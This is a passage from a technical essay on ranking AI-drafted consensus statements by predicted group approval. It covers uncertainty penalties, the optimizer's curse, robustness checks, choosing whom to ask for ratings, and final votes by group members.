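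The variance penalty is unsafe when the distribution has two peaks. Suppose eight of ten models predict 0.90 for a person's approval and two predict 0.10, as they might for someone who could be a strong dissenter. With β = 1, the exact formula and the variance penalty both give 0.68. With β = 0.05, the exact formula gives 0.18, but the penalty gives −0.40, lower than any of the predictions. Under the minimum or the product, one such number could decide the ranking. Hahami and colleagues make the same point with an ensemble of ten, but still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score and a few models provide little information about the distribution's shape beyond its variance. Their paper is purely theoretical.

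### What the experiments tested

The experiment closest to ranking a fixed set of statements is by Liu and colleagues. They built 42,306 pairs of responses from PRISM, trained a reward model on 80% of them and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the reward of any response. In simulations where their model's assumptions were true, such intervals contained the true reward 92% to 95% of the time. They then generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. From the first N answers to each prompt, they picked the one with the highest predicted reward and the one with the highest lower bound, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored both picks.

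| Number of candidates | Highest lower bound | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 254.7 | 253.0 |
| 40 | 299.8 | 294.7 |
| 60 | 281.9 | 276.2 |
| 80 | 261.6 | 258.9 |
| 128 | 249.7 | 244.3 |

The lower bound did better at every N, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Both methods chose worse answers from 128 candidates than from 40, as one would expect if a larger set gives the reward model more chances to overrate an answer. The lower bound made up for only a small part of this loss. Liu and colleagues also tested three variants that add other penalties, and across all four methods the lower-bound version did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. These comparisons share prompts and candidates, so they are far from independent.

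*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains each model in an ensemble on a separate part of the data and favours responses to which all of the models give a high probability. The paper reports better results than a standard training method on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Separate data should make the models' errors less alike, but it would leave each approval model with very little to train on. Bakker and colleagues had about ten training pairs per person, so dividing them among five models would leave about two pairs each.

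Barla and colleagues argue for caution with an example of two actions whose estimated rewards are nearly equal. They consider it more reasonable to choose the less uncertain one. This is right if the group dislikes risk, or if the estimates are raw and the more uncertain action is more likely to be ahead by luck. If each estimate is already the best guess of the true reward and the aim is the highest mean approval, the action with the higher estimate is the better choice even when the difference is small, and no penalty for uncertainty is needed.

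Pan and colleagues tested whether their intervals identify reliable predictions. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated chatbot responses, their model explained 54% of the variation in ratings on the half of the test set where it was most certain. A model without uncertainty estimates explained 36% on a random half. The best competing method reached 53%, so most of the gain comes from having any usable uncertainty estimate. The results cover only predictions on fixed datasets, so they don't show whether the certainty weights improve training.

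None of these experiments combined several people's approvals using the minimum or the product. Liu, Pan, Barla and their colleagues all use a single standard of quality. Lee and colleagues come closest, because their model has a separate distribution for each person. On PRISM, it predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for the model that gives everyone the same scores, and selected better responses for individual users. But each user received their own response, so there was no need to weigh one person's uncertain objection against the others' approval.

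## Checking the ranking against people's own ratings

Only the group's own ratings can show whether a ranking based on predictions is right. In the basic test, the researcher uses the predictions to select a statement from the same drafts under each rule. The group members then rate the selected statements, and the researcher scores these ratings under every rule. If the predictions are good enough, the statement selected under each rule should score highest under that rule.

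In the running example, the mean and the product both select B, so this question can't show whether the system distinguishes between them. Moore and colleagues dealt with this in their survey by separating cases where the sum and the product favour the same proposal from cases where they don't, and a test of an approval model needs the latter.

### The comparison of the three rules

Bakker and colleagues ran such a test. Their system selected statements under the mean, the product and the minimum, and the groups rated them. The researchers calculated all three welfare scores from each group's ratings. They then compared each pair of rules, counting how often one rule's statement beat the other's on each score, excluding ties.

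No rule had the expected advantage on its own criterion. The confidence interval excluded a 50% win rate in only one of the nine comparisons. In that comparison, statements selected by the mean had a higher minimum rating than statements selected by the minimum, the opposite of the expected result. This could easily be luck. If the rules were equally good and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one 95% interval would exclude 50% about 37% of the time.

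Bakker and colleagues explain that the rules lead to similar results because even the mean raises the lowest ratings. Their main evaluation gives this some support. In about half of its rounds with familiar topics, and almost two-thirds of those with new topics, all members who took a side on the initial position statement took the same one, which makes the rules less likely to produce different rankings.

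Prediction error could produce the same results, including the one in the unexpected direction. Suppose all five members approve of one draft at 0.70 and of another at 0.60, so the first is better under every rule. With independent noise of σ = 0.15, ranking by the predicted mean puts the better draft first about 85% of the time, but ranking by the predicted minimum does so only about 76% of the time. The mean rule is better at finding the draft with the higher minimum only because it averages out more of the noise.

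To separate the two explanations, the group would have to rate all 16 candidates. Let s* be the best statement according to the ratings and ŝ the one that the predictions select, both under the same rule W. The welfare lost through prediction error is

$$L_W=W(u(s^*))-W(u(\hat s)).$$

One would also compare the rules' true winners. If the lowest rating is 0.60 for the true winner under the minimum rule and 0.58 for the true winner under the mean rule, the choice of rule hardly matters and Bakker and colleagues' explanation is right. If the lowest ratings are instead 0.60 and 0.40, and the statement that the minimum rule selected from the predictions also has a lowest rating of 0.40, prediction error has eliminated the rule's advantage.

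This experiment would cost about £4,000, compared with about £46,000 for the original study. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% probability takes about 190 comparisons without ties, so this estimate assumes 200 questions. Each question would cost £20, for 16 one-minute ratings from each of five people at the study's average pay of £15 an hour. The experiment would need more questions if some comparisons ended in ties, and fewer if the questions divided the group.

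*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, a later study, compares several ways of producing a statement for the worst-served person, including the original Habermas Machine. It scores the results with a language model rather than people's ratings, and some of the methods use the same score to choose their statements. The comparison therefore tests how well each method finds high-scoring statements, not whether people would agree with them.

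*Generative AI voting* (2024) compares the choices of AI representatives with the real ballots of human voters, first person by person and then in the collective result. Both comparisons are useful because errors in predicting individual ballots may or may not change the collective result.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) compares a language model's predictions of support, on a scale from 0 to 100, with participants' earlier votes on a six-point scale. It reports accuracy, correlation and average absolute error. The researchers convert the votes to the prediction scale by regressing the predictions on the votes. This hides one of the errors that matters most for the minimum, which is predicting support too close to the average. If a model halved the distance of every prediction from the average, the reported error would also halve and the correlation would stay the same, so the model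 could appear more accurate while understating dissent. Asking for the vote and the prediction on the same scale would avoid this.

### The winner's score is too high

The top-ranked statement's predicted score is usually too high, even when each statement's predicted score is right on average. This happens because picking the highest score favours statements the model overestimated as well as good ones. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this effect and named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

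The proof is short. The selected statement ŝ has a predicted score Ŵ at least as high as that of the truly best statement s*, and a true score W no higher. Therefore

$$\hat W(\hat s)-W(\hat s)\ \ge\ \hat W(s^*)-W(s^*).$$

If the predicted scores are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the selected statement's error averages zero or more.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, goes through Smith and Winkler's simplest case, in which all options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal. With three options, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. With ten it is 1.54 too high, and for 16 the figure is 1.77. Under the mean rule with five people, the standard deviation of a score is σ/√5, so the winner's predicted mean is too high by

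$$1.77\times\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt5}\approx 0.79\,\sigma.$$

With σ = 0.15, that is about 0.12. If the group's mean approval were 0.60 for each of sixteen statements, the winner would have a predicted mean of about 0.72.

The effect is smaller when the options differ in quality. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this case were wrong, and they published considerably larger ones in a 2007 correction. The table gives some of the corrected values for three options with equal gaps between neighbours. The gaps and the excess are in standard deviations of one score.

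| Gap between neighbours | Average excess in the winner's score | Best option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The excess grows when members' errors on the same statement are correlated. With a correlation of 0.21, the excess for 16 equal candidates rises from 0.79σ to 1.07σ. Errors shared across statements reduce the excess, because an error that raises every statement equally doesn't change which one wins. If many drafts are near copies, the winner's excess is therefore smaller than it would be with the same number of distinct drafts.

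The minimum rule is less predictable. If all five people like all 16 statements equally, noise lowers each predicted minimum while selection raises the winner's. These effects almost cancel, leaving the winner's score only about 0.06σ too low. But if each statement has one dissenter whose approval is far below everyone else's, the predicted minimum is nearly always the prediction for that person, and the winner's score is about 1.77σ too high. With σ = 0.15, a dissenter whose true approval is 0.30 would have a predicted approval of about 0.56, above neutral.

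Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the true means of the 16 drafts have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise in each predicted mean has a standard deviation of 0.067, the correction keeps 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.067²), or about 36%, of a statement's predicted distance from the average draft. A winner predicted to be 0.12 above average is then probably only about 0.04 above it. Under the mean rule, this changes the reported approval but not the ranking, as long as the noise is the same for every statement.

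Ben-Haim objects that the necessary probabilities are often unknown. He suggests setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option whose estimate could be wrong by the largest multiple of its uncertainty without the true value falling below that minimum. If 0.60 is acceptable, a statement with a score of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.05 beats one with 0.80 and 0.10, because the first has a margin of three times its uncertainty and the second only twice. But this changes which statement wins, and it still requires good estimates of the uncertainty.

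An operator who wants to report how much people approve of a statement should therefore collect new ratings of it. The operator should do the same when people's ratings select the winner, because those ratings also contain some noise. If people rate statements twice, as in Bakker and colleagues' study, the operator could choose the winner by the first ratings and report its second ratings.

### Checks that need few new ratings

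Some checks of a ranking use only the predictions and the residuals from an earlier calibration test. In the most general one, the operator adds randomly drawn residuals to the predictions, ranks the statements again, and repeats this about 1,000 times. To preserve errors that members share, each draw for a statement should take all the members' residuals from a single test statement. If the model predicts some people worse than others, their residuals should be drawn from their own test results or those of similar people.

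In the running example with σ = 0.15, B stays first in about 70% of the redraws under the mean rule, while A stays first in about 35% under the minimum. These percentages measure how easily errors of this size change the winner. They are not the probability that the winner is right, because the original predictions already contain one set of errors and the redraws add a second.

It also helps to count how often each person is pivotal. Under the minimum rule, with five similar members and 16 unrelated statements, each person would be pivotal for about three statements on average, and the chance of a particular person being pivotal for at least eight is below 1%. High counts are more common when some statements are near copies of each other. When someone has a high count, having them rate two or three statements is often enough to tell whether they dislike most of the drafts or the model underestimates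 their approval.

Leaving out one person at a time is a check that can be used with every rule. In the running example, leaving out any one of the four contented people changes none of the winners, but leaving out the fifth person, the only objector, makes C the winner under all three rules. The choice therefore depends on the predictions for that person, so those are the ones to check first. This doesn't mean that the ranking is faulty, since a rule that gives weight to objections should respond when the only objector is removed.

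When the top scores are close, the operator can report a set of statements rather than a single winner. One option is the smallest set that contains the winner in 90% of the redraws. In the example, this set is B and C under the mean, and A and B under the minimum. The group can then choose between the two statements, which takes each person a couple of minutes.

### Whom to ask next

More ratings of the same kind may improve the model very little. Bakker and colleagues' second round of data collection raised the model's pairwise accuracy by only about 1%. Ratings that could change which statement is chosen are more useful.

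Suppose that B has a known mean of 0.82. The model predicts C at 0.95 for the four contented people, with a spread of 0.05 each, and at 0.40 for the fifth, with a spread of 0.30. C leads with a mean of 0.84. The operator can ask one person to rate C, and will switch to B if the answer makes C's mean fall below 0.82. If C leads by g in a group of n, and σᵢ is the spread for the person asked, the average gain in the group's mean approval is

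$$\frac{\sigma_i}{n}\Bigl[\phi(z)-z\bigl(1-\Phi(z)\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad z=\frac{n\,g}{\sigma_i},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Asking the fifth person gains about 0.015 on average. Asking one of the other four gains less than 0.0001, because their answer would almost never change the choice. If C led by 0.10 instead of 0.02, even the fifth person's rating would gain only about 0.001.

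It is therefore best to collect ratings from people whose approval the model predicts poorly, on statements near the top of the ranking. Under the minimum rule, the person must also plausibly have the lowest approval of the statement, since a more precise rating from someone who is clearly satisfied can't change the score.

Tessler and colleagues propose two ways to check predictions with members during a deliberation. The system could ask a member clarifying questions when its predictions of their preferences are uncertain, or it could show members its predictions and let them correct the mistakes. The second option is quick, but people might accept a prediction that is only roughly right, or change their answer to fit it. Asking for a rating before showing the prediction would reduce this risk.

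The form of the question matters too. Halpern and colleagues describe a study that found that, under suitable assumptions, asking people for the best of three responses instead of the better of two reveals nearly everything about the distribution of preferences. This could help a system learn about a large population, but asking a particular member directly is a simpler way to find out whether they can accept a statement.

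The most detailed study of whom to ask is *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A small language model predicts which of two responses each of many simulated users would prefer, and the researchers can replace a limited number of these predictions with the users' true preferences. For each person, they measure how good the resulting data are by

$$U_i=1-\text{average of }(\text{predicted probability}-\text{true choice})^2,$$

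where the true choice is 0 or 1 and a replaced prediction has no error. They then combine the Uᵢ with an isoelastic welfare function, which here decides who receives the next question.

The true choices are unknown beforehand, so the method estimates each error from three larger language models. If the small model gives a preference probability p and the three others average μ, the expected error is

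$$s=\mu(1-p)^2+(1-\mu)p^2.$$

The value of asking person i is then roughly proportional to

$$w_i\,s\,(U_i+0.5)^{-\alpha},$$

where wᵢ is a weight that the operator can set for people who are especially important to the application. The method asks the question with the highest value, updates that person's Uᵢ, and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this step-by-step procedure finds the best possible set of questions for the estimated errors.

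They tested it with a budget of 20% of all comparisons. The table shows 100 times the average Uᵢ for one of their four main datasets. The priority group is a random tenth of the users. In the second-to-last row, its members have double weight and α is 6, while in the other rows everyone has equal weight and α is 0.

| Which comparisons people answer | All users | Worst-predicted 10% | Priority group |
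|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random 20% | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Those on which the three larger models disagree most | 87.4 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| Ding and colleagues' method | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Same method with priority group and α = 6 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Best choice if all errors were known | 96.8 | 94.6 | 97.0 |

For the same number of answers, the method improved the average more than twice as much as random questions did. Inequality aversion made surprisingly little difference, much less than finding the errors did. With equal weights, raising α from 0 to 6 improved the result for the worst-predicted tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four datasets. One likely reason is that the Uᵢ were similar, so even at α = 6, a person with Uᵢ = 0.77 gets only about 1.6 times the weight of a person with Uᵢ = 0.87.

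Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting data. Depending on the dataset, the models achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from training on the full set of true preferences. In a small test, 13 people ranked responses by how well they suited the described users. The method's responses had about the same average rank as those from training on all the true preferences (2.30 against 2.31), but came first less often (27% against 38%).

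The training experiments used synthetic user preferences, and the researchers simulated the questions with existing data. The study measures the quality of the data and the trained models, but doesn't rank statements for a group. A system that selects consensus statements would have to replace s with the chance that an answer changes which statement is selected, since a large error does no harm if the draft has no chance of being selected.

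The method also misses errors that all the models share. If the small model and the three larger ones all give a 90% probability that a person approves of a response, but the person rejects it, the estimated error is 0.09 while the true error is 0.81. The method would then direct its questions to other people, even though the operator needs to hear from people like this one. Choosing some of the questions at random would give such people a chance of being asked.

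### Letting the group decide

The strongest safeguard is a final vote by the real members, who can reject a bad statement that a prediction error put on the shortlist. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that ends this way. AI and human experts help prepare the collective statements, and both can introduce errors, so in the final step all participants vote on all the remaining statements. This step uses no AI predictions, and a fixed, reproducible calculation gives the result.

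Each participant rates their agreement with every statement on a five-point scale and also ranks the statements. The ratings show whether anybody rejects a statement, and the rankings help set priorities when everybody agrees with several. The operator must also choose a rule for combining the votes, because a final vote under the Schulze method would still choose C in the running example.

People can't vote for a good statement if prediction errors have kept it off the shortlist. Suppose five people are asked to choose among 16 drafts, one with a true mean rating of 0.70 and the other 15 with 0.60, and the prediction of each person's rating has independent noise of σ = 0.15. The best draft has the highest predicted mean only about 42% of the time. It is in the top four about 77% of the time and in the top eight about 92%. A shortlist of four would therefore leave out the best draft in nearly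 a quarter of cases.

Systematic errors are worse, because they can remove the same kind of statement from the shortlist every time. If shrinkage moves the fifth person's predictions 70% of the way towards the approvals of the other four, A has the lowest predicted score under all three rules, so a shortlist of two contains B and C. A vote under the minimum rule would then choose B over C, but it couldn't choose A.

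A more varied shortlist reduces this risk. It could include the top statement under each rule, the predicted favourite of any member whom the model predicts poorly, and a randomly chosen draft. Over many questions, members' ratings of the random drafts show how good the discarded drafts are. If the random drafts often get higher ratings than the model's first choice, the predictions are causing good statements to be discarded.

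The vote also can't select a statement that the language model never wrote. Tessler and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine did nothing specific to make its drafts diverse or representative beyond preventing exact duplicates. They suggest that the drafts as a whole should reflect the range of opinions in the group. Members could also add their own statements to the shortlist, so that a person the model misunderstands could still put an acceptable text before the group.
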